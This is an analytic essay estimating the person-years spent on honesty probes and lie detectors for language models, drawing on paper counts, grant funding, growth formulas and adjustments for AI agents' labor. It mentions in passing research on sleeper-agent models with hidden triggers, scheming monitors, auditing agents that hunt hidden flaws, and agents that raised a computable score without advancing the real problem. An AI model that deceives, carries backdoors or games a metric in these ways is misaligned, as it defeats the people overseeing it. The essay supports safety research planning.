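AI-written research may also make paper counts a less reliable measure of human labor. Contaldi (2026), in *Is the arXiv Apocalypse upon us?*, found that arXiv submissions outside computer science ran 17% above trend from December 2025 to September 2026, after the release of AI systems that can work for long periods unsupervised. The categories for artificial intelligence and language processing showed no such departure from trend. Counts from October 2026 on will be harder to compare with earlier ones because arXiv now allows each person only two new submissions a month.

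### Converting the lie-detector papers

The survey's lie-detector entry is small enough to convert by hand. It lists ten outputs, but one of them, an update on sandbagging from the UK AI Security Institute, appears twice. The nine distinct outputs have 4, 9, 3, 3, 5, 4, 2, 7 and 4 authors, which makes 41 slots. Four people appear on two outputs each, so there are 37 different authors. (A program that failed to notice the duplicate would count 50 slots.)

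If each slot took between a quarter and half of a year, the total for the twelve months the survey covers is 10.25 to 20.5 person-years, or roughly 10 to 20. That averages 1.1 to 2.3 person-years per output.

Direct estimates of how long a paper takes are much lower. *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist* (2025) assesses a system that writes research papers automatically, and estimates that a person would need 10 to 40 hours to write a paper of similarly low quality. In *An AI Co-Data-Scientist for Prioritizing Candidate Biomarkers from Wearable Sensor Data* (2026), reviewers estimated how long its kind of data analysis would take by hand. Their 34 responses averaged 37 person-days and ranged from 5 to 90. *Orchestrating LLM Agents for Scientific Research* (2026) puts a project on generating and testing exam questions at about six months of full-time work by a doctoral student.

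These three figures are informal guesses from papers that compare AI tools with human researchers. Anyone promoting such a tool has, if anything, a reason to overestimate how long the work takes humans. But the guesses cover projects whose design is already settled, so they leave out most of the time spent finding a question worth asking and trying approaches that fail.

The figures from Li, Niu and colleagues allow a check that starts from papers per author. If the average author appears on 2.36 papers a year and does nothing else, each author slot on a paper takes 0.42 years. Most authors also teach, study or do other work, so the real figure for people who published that year should be lower. The average leaves out researchers who worked all year and published nothing, and counting their time would raise the figure.

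With a working year of 225 days or 1,800 hours, the alternatives for the nine outputs are:

| Assumption | Person-years per output | Person-years for nine outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 40 hours per paper | 0.02 | 0.2 |
| 37 person-days per paper | 0.16 | 1.5 |
| Six months per paper | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| A quarter of a year per slot | 1.1 | 10 |
| 0.42 years per slot | 1.9 | 17 |
| Half a year per slot | 2.3 | 21 |

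The first two rows are too low for original research by a team. Half a year per slot looks too high, since the average author could not fit 2.36 such slots into a year. That leaves about 4.5 to 17 person-years, which is easier to defend than 10 to 20, although the ranges overlap a lot.

Labor per paper also depends on who writes it. In 2025, computer scientists who had also published in 2021 averaged 0.99 fractional papers, while those who first appeared on arXiv after 2021 averaged 0.33. If everyone worked full-time, nine papers would take the first group about 9 person-years and the second about 27. A subproblem that attracts many newcomers may therefore require much more labor per paper than one with a few experienced teams.

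The nine outputs do not cover everything published on lie detection that year. The survey's team says it missed papers and mostly captured work on problems "you can write a paper on already". The converted figure falls near the low end of the team's own estimate for the topic, but this is weak confirmation because the same people compiled the list of papers and guessed the number of researchers, and one may well have influenced the other.

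### Errors that the multiplier can't fix

A company team that builds a probe and publishes nothing has zero author slots, so its estimated labor is zero whatever multiplier is used. Scaling up the published total to include such work requires assuming that companies publish the same fraction of their work on every subproblem. That seems unlikely for honesty monitoring, since a company might prefer not to disclose a detector it uses on its own models.

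Failed projects raise a similar problem. *Position* (2024), which urges machine learning researchers to publish negative results, argues that many methods fail and that people in the same specialty repeat each other's work. If half of all projects on honesty probes led to no paper and took as long as the successful ones, the total labor would be twice the labor behind the published papers. Doubling makes sense for an estimate based on the time spent on each successful paper. Applied to the figure of 0.42 years per slot, it would count some failures twice, because that figure already includes the failed projects of anyone who published something else that year.

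Conference counts leave out rejected papers too, although those also took work.

Honorary authorship inflates the count, because some people are listed on a paper for running the laboratory or giving brief advice. If one author of each lie-detector output had contributed almost nothing, the number of useful author slots would fall from 41 to 32. Li, Niu and colleagues found that many authors earned less than a quarter of one paper's credit in 2025, and that 90% of them had a single paper with at least five authors. Some of them may have done months of work, but an author list doesn't show who did. A statement of who did what would help, where a paper has one.

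Publication delay matters most when a field is growing fast. The deadline for ICLR falls in the year before the conference, so the papers counted for 2025 reflect work from 2024 or earlier. In Silva's count, safety papers more than doubled between 2024 and 2025. If labor grew at the same pace and papers lag it by a year, the labor under way in 2025 was over twice what we would estimate from that year's papers. Preprints shorten the delay, which is another reason to include them.

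Relabeling can make a field appear to grow when its researchers have barely changed what they do. Silva's rules classify attacks on narrow image models as reliability research and attacks on language models as safety. A researcher who switches from attacking image models to attacking language models therefore starts to count toward safety, perhaps while using much the same methods. Work on attacking, defending, restricting and testing models rose from 18% of safety papers in 2020 to 60% in 2025, which is consistent with relabeling.

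Safety papers in this count increased eightfold from 2023 to 2025, while the technical staff on McAleese's list of safety organizations grew by only 16%. Hiring that McAleese's method misses can hardly explain the whole difference. If each paper takes between half a person-year and two person-years, the 1,282 papers from 2025 represent about 640 to 2,600 person-years, compared with 604 people on the list. Much of this research must come from universities and other places that the list leaves out. Some researchers there have probably worked on related problems for years under another name, and that work should count toward the stock of labor if it helped.

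Finally, a paper can belong to more than one subproblem. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh allow up to three categories per paper, so adding their category totals would count some papers three times. Li, Niu and colleagues divide each paper equally among its categories when they compare subfields, which keeps the total correct but assumes the authors split their time evenly.

The same adjustment works for the nine lie-detector outputs. One of them, with seven authors, uses probes to detect high-stakes conversations rather than dishonesty. Leaving it out and moving two of the four author slots for Liars' Bench to the entry on deception tests reduces the total from 41 slots to 32. With the same range of time per slot as before, the estimate for lie detection falls to about 3.5 to 13.5 person-years.

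## Converting funding to labor and combining the counts

Labor can also be estimated from research spending. Economists who study growth often do this because spending is easier to find than the number of people it paid for. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, treat growth as the product of the effective number of researchers and their productivity. To get the effective number of researchers, they divide spending by an estimate of researchers' wages, as Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) explain in *Estimating Idea Production*, a survey of methods.

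An effective researcher in this sense is a unit of spending and need not be a person. If a laboratory spends $1 million a year on salaries and $1 million on computers, and a researcher costs $100,000, the division gives 20 effective researchers, although only 10 people work there. An analyst who wants to count people has to take out the other costs first:

person-years = S × (1 − c) / (w × (1 + h))

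Here S is the total grant, c is the share that goes to computing, travel and other direct costs, w is the yearly cost of employing one researcher, and h is the ratio of overhead (such as rent and administration) to staff costs.

### A worked example

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) leads the Alignment Project, a fund financed by governments, companies and foundations. According to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*, the first round awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, with computing credits available on top. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) lists staff, equipment, software, computing, travel and some overhead as costs a grant can cover, but gives no typical split, so the assumptions below are guesses.

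| | Expensive | Middle | Cheap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing and other direct costs (c) | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Overhead on staff costs (h) | 50% | 25% | 10% |
| Cost of one researcher per year (w) | £120,000 | £80,000 | £60,000 |
| Person-years from £27 million | 113 | 243 | 389 |
| Total cost per person-year | £240,000 | £111,000 | £69,000 |

Salary affects the answer most. Starting from the middle column, moving salary (w) across its whole range changes the answer by a factor of 2, compared with about 1.4 for overhead and about 1.3 for computing.

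One of the grants offers a rough check. The ELLIS Institute (2026), in Tübingen, announced that its grant would pay five researchers to work full-time for two years, or ten person-years. The announcement doesn't give the sum, but if the grant stayed within the usual limit of £1 million, each person-year cost at most £100,000 in total. At that price, £27 million would pay for at least 270 person-years, so the expensive column probably overstates the cost of European academics, though it may be about right for a nonprofit in San Francisco.

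These person-years are also spread over time. Projects in the fund usually last 6 to 24 months. If all of them ran for two years, 243 person-years would equal about 120 FTEs in each year, and adding all 243 to a single year's labor would double the fund's contribution.

### When more money does not mean more people

The conversion works best when spending changes slowly. Erdil and colleagues warn that doubling spending may not double the real research input, because it can push up researchers' wages. Dividing by wages partly corrects for this, but the next person hired may also be less productive than the average current researcher.

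AI safety funding is now growing fast enough for this to matter. Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder, committed $168 million to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, according to Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). It was on track for more than $1 billion in 2026, and in August alone it committed $352 million. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a running list of who funds the field, has figures that add up to roughly $550 million for all the listed funders in 2025 and $1.8 billion expected for 2026. (Some of that is double counting, because funders sometimes give through each other.)

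The number of researchers probably did not triple along with spending. Coefficient Giving encourages the organizations it supports to consider larger computing budgets and higher salaries, both of which raise the cost of a person-year. If spending triples while labor grows by half, an analyst who keeps using the old cost per person-year will estimate twice the actual total labor.

Many people do seem to want to do this work. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions, 60 of which were funded. More money could have funded more applications, but the reviewers presumably thought the rejected proposals were weaker, so the problem of the next hire applies here too.

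Even the 2025 total gives an implausibly high estimate of labor. At $250,000 per person-year, $351 million would pay for 1,400 person-years, but the staff lists show roughly 1,100 people in the whole field, including company employees whom Coefficient Giving does not pay. The estimate is too high partly because commitments often cover several years. Redwood Research, which studies how to control untrustworthy AI systems, is to get more than $70 million over two years, and the research group Epoch AI is to get $68 million over three.

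### Grants by research area

Funders rarely publish their spending by subproblem, and outsiders who try to sort the grants get very different totals. For 2024, *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding* found $28 million of technical safety grants in the database of Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*, in the AI policy publication Transformer, puts the funder's technical alignment and oversight projects that year at around $12 million. The funder's own total of $168 million is 14 times Transformer's figure because it also includes security and fieldbuilding.

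Evaluations and benchmarks took 68% of the $28 million. That leaves about $9 million for interpretability, robustness, forecasting and everything else, so honesty probes could have received only part of that. But the post classified most grants by name alone and acknowledges that there were errors.

The best evidence for 2025 is Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals*, which describes a plan to spend roughly $40 million over five months on 21 research areas. An even split would give activation monitoring, which includes probes, about $1.9 million. It overlaps with two other areas, practical uses of interpretability (which include probing) and tests of whether models can hide dangerous behavior. All three together would get $5.7 million. The actual split could be very different, since activation monitoring was not among the funder's favorites.

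The Alignment Project is even harder to divide. UK AISI's *Interpretability*, part of the fund's research agenda, lists lie detection as a problem, but the 60 projects range over mathematics, economics and cognitive science. The announcement describes three projects, none mainly about detecting lies. The ELLIS grant comes closer. Its researchers study whether models can detect that they are being tested, and they plan to release probing methods that honesty researchers could reuse. Whether this work counts as labor on honesty probes depends on how broadly that subproblem is defined.

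Schmidt Sciences, a foundation funded by Eric and Wendy Schmidt, has the most relevant program. Its 2026 call for proposals is entirely about detecting deceptive behavior in language models, steering models away from it, and applying the resulting methods. Grants run from $300,000 to $1 million over one to three years, with overhead capped at 10%. Applicants can request computing either as money or as access to the foundation's own machines.

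The conversion depends on whether a team uses the foundation's computers or pays for its own computing. Take a grant of $650,000, the middle of the range, with overhead at 10% of direct costs and researchers at $150,000 a year. If the team uses the foundation's computers, the grant pays for 3.9 person-years. If the team spends 30% of its direct costs on computing, the grant pays for 2.8. The call gives no total, but ten such grants would supply 28 to 39 person-years, more than the 3.5 to 13.5 estimated from a year's published papers on lie detection. They would cost $6.5 million, about a third of the $20 million that the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* expects Schmidt Sciences to spend on safety in 2026. However, some of that labor would go to steering. Most of the work would also fall in 2027 or later, since the foundation planned its decisions for the summer of 2026.

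Other grants are less informative. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 recipients of more than $5 million in total. One of them, Apollo Research, is building monitors for scheming, but these are black-box. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) describes funding for research and fieldbuilding in general, so the sum is of little use for estimating how many people at FAR.AI work on deception.

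AI companies publish almost no figures on their safety research spending by topic, though they do substantial work on lie detection. Employees of Anthropic or UK AISI appear to fill at least 14 of the 41 author slots in the lie-detector entry from Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety. Grants do not pay their salaries, so an estimate based on grants misses at least a third of even the published work.

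At $150,000 to $250,000 per person-year, all costs included, the $1.9 million to $5.7 million from the 2025 call would pay for roughly 8 to 38 person-years, or 4 to 19 FTEs over two years. If these are two-thirds of the total flow, the total is 6 to 29 FTEs. This estimate is more likely to be too low than too high because it leaves out people on older grants and on general-purpose grants like FAR.AI's.

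### From flow to stock

All these figures are flows. To get the stock, suppose that the flow has grown exponentially at a continuous rate g and now stands at F. The flow s years ago was then F × e^(−gs), and adding up all past years gives a simple result:

stock = ∫₀^∞ F e^(−gs) ds = F/g

The continuous rate is the natural logarithm of the yearly growth factor, so 21% a year means g = ln(1.21) = 0.191. For the whole technical field, the original staff count of 620 FTEs gives 620/0.191, or about 3,250 person-years. The corrected count of 604 gives about 3,170. The 21% came from a curve that assumes constant staff sizes, so the formula depends on that assumption too. The estimate that assumed straight-line staff growth was only 1,900 person-years, so the true stock could easily be a third lower than the formula gives.

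The same formula gives two quite different answers for lie and deception detectors, with their 10 to 50 FTEs in 2025:

| Assumed past growth | g | Stock in late 2025 (person-years) | Share of the stock more than three years old |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21% a year | 0.191 | 52–262 | 56% |
| Doubling every year | 0.693 | 14–72 | 12.5% |

The last column is the reason to prefer the second row. With 21% growth, more than half of all labor spent on lie detectors for language models would have come before 2023. Little work on probing these models for falsehood was published before then, so dozens of person-years would have to have produced almost no papers.

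More generally, Erdil and colleagues point out that in a new field, a narrow measure of research input can grow far faster than a broad one because it starts from a lower base. Their example is computer chess, where one could count only the people who work on the leading engines or everyone who works on game-playing programs. A topic with five people can double in a year if one more team starts working on it, which a field of 600 can't easily do.

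Doubling every year is still a guess. If 10 to 50 people had started at the beginning of 2023 and their number had stayed constant, the stock would be about 30 to 150 person-years. The formula also treats F as the flow at the end of the period. If 10 to 50 is instead the average over the survey's twelve months, doubling gives yearly totals, counting backward, of 10, 5, 2.5 and so on at the low end, and the stock is 20 to 100 person-years.

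Extending the figure to late 2026 adds one more year of labor to the 14 to 72 person-years. If the flow stays constant at 10 to 50 FTEs, the stock reaches 24 to 122 person-years. If the flow grows 21% over the year, the stock reaches 25 to 127, and if the flow doubles again, 29 to 144. These differences are small compared with the fivefold uncertainty in the initial number of people. Growth between zero and a doubling seems most likely, because funding rose steeply in 2026 but new grants take months to turn into new staff.

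### Combining the estimates

Three kinds of evidence help estimate the labor that went into lie detection in the year to November 2025. The list of safety organizations doesn't help because it can't be split by topic. The paper estimate of 3.5 to 13.5 person-years covers only listed outputs, so the table shows double that range. The factor of two is a guess to allow for missed papers, failed projects and unpublished work.

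| Evidence | Flow (FTE) |
|---|---|
| Survey's direct guess | 10–50 |
| Papers, doubled | 7–27 |
| Grants, plus a third for work they do not fund | 6–29 |

The three estimates are not independent because they have several errors in common. The answer could therefore lie outside the range where all three agree, between 10 and 27.

The most serious problem is that all three counts miss secret work at AI companies. The table's allowances for hidden work either come from published papers or have no source, so the agreement between the rows is not evidence that there is little secret work.

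The estimates may also share an error in which work they count, because the paper estimate and the correction for company work in the grant estimate both use the survey's own list of outputs. Anyone who thinks that general work on probes should count would have to raise all three rows together. Bloom and colleagues had a similar problem when they considered studying the falling price of light, to which electric generators, compact fluorescent bulbs and LEDs had all contributed. According to Erdil and colleagues, Bloom's team dropped the case because they did not know how to construct a measure that captured all the relevant research.

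Errors specific to one method tend to cancel when the estimates are averaged. A wrong guess about salaries affects only the grant estimate, and a wrong guess about the time behind each author slot affects mainly the paper-based estimate. Suppose each of the three estimates is typically off by a factor of two for independent reasons, and all three are off by another factor of two for a shared reason. A single estimate would then typically be wrong by a factor of about 2.7. Averaging the three would reduce this to 2.2, but averaging even a hundred estimates of the same kind would never reduce it below 2.

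For that reason, the combined range should stay wide. The medians of the three lower ends and the three upper ends give a range of 7 to 29 FTEs. This rule of thumb mainly discounts the survey's upper figure of 50, which would require most of the labor to have appeared in neither papers nor grants.

Not all of these people work on probes. The survey includes eight distinct outputs on dishonesty. Five have titles that point to probes or other methods for reading a model's internals, and the other three use or compare lie detectors more generally. If between five-eighths and all of the labor concerns probes, the flow into honesty probes was about 4 to 29 FTEs.

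With yearly doubling up to that point, the stock in late 2025 was about 6 to 42 person-years. Another year at a constant flow raises the low end to 11, and another doubling raises the high end to 84. A reasonable range for all human labor spent on honesty probes by late 2026 is therefore 11 to 84 person-years, or 30 if a single number is needed. Secret company work could put the true figure above this range, but few of the likely errors would put it below.

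## Adjusting for skill, computing and AI labor

The estimate of 11 to 84 person-years on honesty probes gives a year from an experienced researcher inside a frontier AI company the same weight as a year from a new doctoral student with one rented processor. It counts work by AI agents as zero. Effective labor is meant to correct for this by restating all the work on a problem in years of one reference researcher, who has typical skill, a typical computing budget and the methods of some base year.

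A simple version of the formula is:

E = (qH + M) × kᵇ × s

Here H is human person-years, and q is their average skill relative to the reference researcher. M is the work done by AI systems, measured by how long the reference researcher would have needed to do it. The variable k is the computing available per worker for experiments, also relative to the reference, and b is how strongly output responds to it. The variable s is the factor by which knowledge and tools from outside the subproblem have raised everyone's productivity.

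The computing term is a simplified form of an equation that Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson (2022), in *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D*, use for the production of ideas. In their version, new ideas depend on research capital K and research labor L through the product KᵝLᵞ, and separately on the stock of existing ideas. If the two exponents add up to 1, the product equals L × (K/L)ᵝ, which is labor times a factor for capital per worker. (Their model doesn't require the exponents to add up to 1, so this is a convenience.)

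### What a missing term does to a forecast

As an invented example, suppose a subproblem has 15 full-time researchers and needs another 30 effective person-years. Many of the researchers are new, so q is 0.8. AI agents add the equivalent of 10 people. Each worker has twice the reference computing budget, b is 0.3, and outside advances make everyone 30% more productive.

| Calculation | Effective person-years per year | Months to reach 30 |
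|---|---|---|
| All terms included | 35.2 | 10.2 |
| Skill left out (q = 1) | 40.0 | 9.0 |
| Computing left out | 28.6 | 12.6 |
| Outside advances left out | 27.1 | 13.3 |
| AI labor left out | 19.2 | 18.7 |
| Human person-years only | 15.0 | 24.0 |

Leaving out AI labor causes the largest error here, and the error would be larger over a longer horizon if AI labor is growing. Ignoring every other adjustment, a harder problem that needs 300 more person-years would take 15 people 20 years. If AI agents add the equivalent of 10 people now and that number doubles every year, the same work would take about 4.1 years.

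### Skill

A single average for skill works reasonably well in a field of 600 people but can fail badly in a field of ten. If one of ten researchers is ten times as productive as each of the others, that person does 10 of the group's 19 units of work. If that person changes topic, the total falls by more than half while the headcount falls by a tenth. Research on honesty probes, with an estimated 4 to 29 full-time people, is a field of roughly this size.

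Past publications, the obvious basis for estimating q, are an unreliable guide to it. Li and colleagues grouped computer scientists who had published similar amounts from 2018 to 2020 and followed them to 2025. The gaps between authors widened even within these groups.

Besiroglu and colleagues trained a neural network to estimate the human capital of machine learning authors. Their estimates explain 60 to 80% of the variation in important publication outcomes, compared with less than 20% for standard linear models. However, these outcomes measure success at publishing, and a researcher could be very good at writing papers on probes that no company can use.

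### Computing and access to models

Besiroglu and colleagues studied 151 image-recognition models published between 2012 and 2021 and concluded that a firm doing research with deep learning would be roughly five times as capital-intensive as current American research in science and engineering. Capital equipment takes about 6% of academic research spending in those fields, so if "five times" means five times that share, capital would take about 30% of the firm's research spending. In a competitive market, an input's share of spending reflects how much output responds to it, so 0.3 is a defensible starting guess for b. With b at 0.3, doubling the computing per person raises effective labor by 23%, and multiplying it by ten roughly doubles effective labor.

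This value probably doesn't apply directly to probes. Training a linear probe takes little compute once the activations exist. Most of the compute goes to generating thousands of conversations and running a large model over them, and beyond some point more compute adds little if nobody knows which answers are lies.

Access to models is harder to include in the formula, because it can be all or nothing. Outsiders usually can't obtain the activations of the most capable commercial models. They can still learn a great deal by probing an openly available model, as Zhang and colleagues did in *AgentDecept*. But if the problem is whether a probe works on a company's newest model, a year of outside work may be worth very little until someone inside the company repeats it.

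Shared equipment can raise the output of people who didn't build it. Besiroglu and colleagues cite a study of the Diamond Light Source, a large British X-ray facility, which found that after it opened, nearby scientists published more relative to those elsewhere in the country. A public computing cluster with good open-weight models (whose parameters anyone can download) might also raise output in probe research.

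### Knowledge that arrives free

Open-weight models improve because companies compete to build better ones. This gives researchers who train honesty probes more realistic models to study without spending their own time on building them. General interpretability research also helps by producing free software for extracting activations and better methods for reading them.

Spillovers are the benefits that research brings to people other than those who invest in it. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation might affect the economy, has an optional component for them. Investors who don't count spillovers invest less than would be best for society as a whole. A labor estimate that counts only a subproblem's own researchers also misses these benefits.

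Ignoring other causes of progress can produce a convincing but false relationship between labor and progress. Suppose that over two years the labor spent on probes doubled and detection improved, but the available models also became much easier to probe. A curve fitted to labor alone would attribute all of the improvement to labor. If the models then stopped becoming easier to probe, the forecast would be too optimistic, even with a perfect count of researchers.

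Researchers could separate the two by applying a fixed probe-training method to successive open models. Any improvement in detection would have come without new probe research, so it would count toward s. The comparison would need equally difficult lies for each model, which is hard to arrange because more capable models may lie more skillfully.

An analyst could instead add the relevant part of the interpretability researchers' time to H, but would then have to exclude their contribution from s.

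### How much research AI systems now do

*GATE* separates two ways automation can grow. The extensive margin is the share of tasks that AI can do. The intensive margin is the number of "digital worker" equivalents available for those tasks. If a laboratory had the equivalent of a million workers for writing code but none for deciding which experiment matters, adding another million coders would change very little.

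Heavy use of AI is hard to turn into a value for M, as Google's own statements show. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report published in October, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", but did find that AI was automating some components of the research with humans still involved. That month, the news site Decrypt reported that AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but that humans still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes.

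By the end of November, the lab's chief was giving AI more credit. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) describes an interview in which Koray Kavukcuoglu called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. Here the term means that AI systems help scientists design, train and debug their successors.

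The two statements conflict less than they appear to, because "no significant acceleration" compares progress with its earlier trend, while "a major factor" compares it with what would have happened without AI. If each advance is harder to find than the last, a lab could need a great deal of AI labor just to stay on trend. Use of AI may also have increased between the two dates. The October finding doesn't imply that M is zero, but it deserves more weight in estimating M because it came from an assessment of the whole research process, while the interview gave no measurement.

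Outside experts also disagree about what heavy use of AI means. *When AI Builds AI*, a report by Toner, Beers and colleagues on an expert workshop, describes some observers who see it as a sign that fully automated AI research is coming and others who see it as a mundane extension of existing software tools.

The disagreement arises partly because some stages of research speed up much more than others. *Where is the acceleration of science?* (Brand, 2026) cites estimates by Demirer, Musolff and Yang that AI use increases lines of code more than tenfold but has a far smaller effect on software releases. Brand then looked for similar effects in research papers and found that the number of papers in arXiv's artificial intelligence category had more than quadrupled in recent years, but other large categories showed little acceleration. The number of theorems per paper was flat.

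Brand also had AI agents check 4,800 proofs from theory papers. The share of proofs with errors seems to have risen slightly in 2025, though it should have fallen if authors were routinely using AI to check their work. Brand suspects that many researchers hadn't adopted the tools. The post dates from June 2026 and its full-year data end in 2025, so it is weak evidence about the most recent systems.

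The tasks that AI doesn't speed up limit M. Suppose researchers on honesty probes spend 40% of their time on code and training runs, 40% on making and checking examples of lies, and 20% on choosing what to try and writing it up. If AI makes only the code and training runs ten times faster, a project takes 64% as long as before. The same people can then do about 1.56 times as much work, so M is 0.56 times H (with q at 1). Even if the code and training runs took no time at all, they could do only 1.67 times as much. For a year's flow of 4 to 29 FTEs, the tenfold speedup would add the equivalent of roughly 2 to 16 person-years, but the time shares are guesses.

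AI labor might also help safety research less than it helps capabilities research. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) lists this among the consequences that existing data can't settle. Most of the data come from capability benchmarks, which may not reflect real research. Analysts should therefore be wary of applying a speed-up measured in general software work to honesty probes.

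### Agents doing alignment research

A few experiments have tested AI agents on alignment research directly. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), Anthropic gave agents a model it had trained to have a hidden flaw and asked them to find the flaw. Three of four human teams had earlier succeeded at the same task, with up to three days to work. A single run of the agent found the flaw 13% of the time, and the rate rose to 42% when another agent combined the findings of many runs.

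Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) compared humans and AI agents on training a strong model using only labels from a weaker one, a stand-in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. A score of 0% meant the strong model did no better than the weak one, and 100% meant it did as well as if it had been trained on correct labels. Two human researchers scored 23% after seven days. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then scored 97% in five days, using 800 agent-hours and about $18,000.

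The agents had about seven times as many working hours as the two people, if the people worked eight hours a day. The comparison also leaves out the time people spent designing the task and its score. The agents' best method recovered 94% of the gap on new mathematics problems but only 47% on coding. When Anthropic tried the method at production scale on Claude Sonnet 4, it produced no statistically significant improvement. So the agents were very good at raising a score that a computer could calculate, but it is much less clear how far they advanced the underlying problem.

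### A conjecture proved on the third day

Mathematics gives the clearest test of whether person-years still work as a unit. A conjecture by the computer scientists Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis remained open for well over a decade. It implies that, for yes-or-no questions on most random inputs, a quantum computer can't need exponentially fewer reads of the data than an ordinary one. In November 2026 the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the conjecture. The Quantum Insider reported that the company's research system, using an unreleased Anthropic model, found the proof on the third day of a run.

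Suppose, for illustration, that people had spent 100 person-years on the conjecture over 15 years. At that rate, they would have added about 0.05 person-years during the three days of the run. A plot of human labor would therefore have shown almost no change when the problem was solved. Adjusting the slope of the curve wouldn't have helped, because the plot left out the input that produced the solution.

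It would be equally wrong to equate the run with a particular number of human years, because people hadn't finished and nobody knows how long they would have needed. The system could draw on everything mathematicians had already published about related problems, which is a spillover, and people had to build the system before it could run. We can also learn little from a famous success about how many other open problems similar systems have attempted without result.

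The proof was also unusually easy to check. It has a certificate from Lean, a program that verifies each logical step, and human experts have since checked it. When checking is quick and reliable, a system can make an enormous number of attempts and discard the failures. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, there is about a 95% chance that at least one of 3,000 independent attempts will succeed.

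Now suppose the same 3,000 attempts are candidate lie detectors, and people disagree about which test answers are lies. If an expert needs two days to judge each candidate, judging them all takes 6,000 working days, or about 27 person-years. An automatic test would be faster, but if it approves every good detector and 5% of the bad ones, it will approve about 3 good detectors and 150 bad ones. Running more agents would then mostly produce more bad detectors that pass the test.

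For this reason, a forecast for honesty probes shouldn't assume the same speed-up as in mathematics. AI agents may already be able to do most of the checkable work, such as finding the probe with the best score on a fixed benchmark. But human judgment may limit progress for longer in establishing that the benchmark contains real lies.

### Which unit to use

Human hours have a stable meaning and are easy to compare with older records. But they exclude work that people don't do themselves, which is a growing share of the total.

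Computing use is at least observable, although its price in dollars can mislead. Brand used up a $200-a-month subscription and estimated that the same usage would have cost more than $1,000 at the rates charged to developers. Counting operations instead of dollars avoids that problem, but an operation in a better model accomplishes more. *GATE* handles this with "effective compute", which adjusts computing for improvements in algorithms. *GATE* acknowledges that this measure reduces those improvements to one dimension and ignores, among other things, data quality.

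M requires human-equivalent hours, which would be the best unit if they could always be measured. Researchers can measure them when people have completed the same task and someone has timed them, but not for the most important results, which are often ones people couldn't reach.

The labor estimate for the Anthropic experiment on weak supervision depends heavily on the unit used. At 1,800 hours per working year, 800 agent-hours is 0.44 person-years. At $150,000 per person-year, $18,000 would have paid for 0.12 person-years. The amount of human labor needed to match the result is unknown, because the people stopped at 23% and might have needed anywhere from another week to another decade to reach 97%.

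An analyst is therefore better off recording human person-years and computing as separate series, and converting AI work into human-equivalent time only for tasks that people have also done. For honesty probes, the figure of 11 to 84 person-years can serve as the human series. There doesn't seem to be a computing series yet, but funders could start one by asking grantees how much they spend on AI agents and which parts of the research the agents do.

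## Measuring progress on honesty probes

A forecast needs both the labor spent on honesty probes, estimated at 11 to 84 person-years, and a measure of how much that labor improved them. Each measurement should use the same test, the same labels and the same rule for setting the alarm threshold. The score should rise only when probes get better at the job a developer would use them for. Equal increases in the score should also represent roughly equal progress, because a model that links labor to progress will treat them as equal.

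### Rescaling the score

AUROC fails the requirement of equal steps because it can't go above 1. A probe's error, 1 − AUROC, is the share of pairs (one lie and one honest answer) that it ranks the wrong way round. Going from 0.70 to 0.71 lowers the error from 0.30 to 0.29, which hardly changes anything. Going from 0.98 to 0.99 looks like the same step but halves the error, from 0.02 to 0.01. One solution is to count how many times the error has halved, starting from pure guessing:

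halvings = log₂(0.5 / (1 − AUROC))

| AUROC | Error | Halvings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.74 |
| 0.71 | 0.29 | 0.79 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 2.32 |
| 0.98 | 0.02 | 4.64 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 5.64 |

The rescaled score is very sensitive to labelling mistakes when a probe is close to perfect. Suppose 5% of the honest test answers and 5% of the dishonest ones have the wrong label. A probe that separates real lies from honest answers perfectly will score only about 0.95, or 3.3 halvings. A probe that scores much higher on that test has probably learned the mistakes.

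A high AUROC also guarantees little at a strict threshold, as the probe in *AgentDecept* showed. AUROC is the area under a curve that plots the share of lies caught against the false positive rate, and this curve never goes down. If a probe catches a share c of lies at a false positive rate f, the area must lie between c(1 − f) and cf + (1 − f). A probe with the *AgentDecept* probe's AUROC of 0.979 could therefore catch no lies at a 1% false positive rate, and only an AUROC of at least 0.999 guarantees catching 90%. A low AUROC is more informative, because a probe that scores 0.63 can't catch more than 64% of lies at that rate.

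### Early probes

Researchers began reading truth from language models' activations around 2022. According to *Not One Belief* (2026), Burns and colleagues found latent knowledge in models without labels, Azaria and Mitchell trained a classifier on true and false statements, and Marks and Tegmark reported a linear structure that separates the two. *How to Catch an AI Liar* (2023) describes a detector that asks the suspect model a fixed set of unrelated yes-or-no questions and classifies the pattern of answers, without using activations.

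Orgad and colleagues found early on that truthfulness probes work across similar tasks, such as different kinds of factual recall, but fail on very different ones (recounted in *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?*, 2026). They concluded that models encode several distinct notions of truthfulness.

In 2024, Anthropic tested a probe on "sleeper agents", models it had trained to misbehave when a trigger appeared. The researchers built the probe from generic pairs, such as "Are you doing something dangerous?" answered once with yes and once with no. It reached an AUROC above 0.99 without any information about the triggers. Anthropic attributed this to how prominently these models represent whether they are about to misbehave. The probe got this near-perfect score when few people worked on the subject, but later work gives little reason to think that the general problem was close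 to solved.

### The Apollo probe

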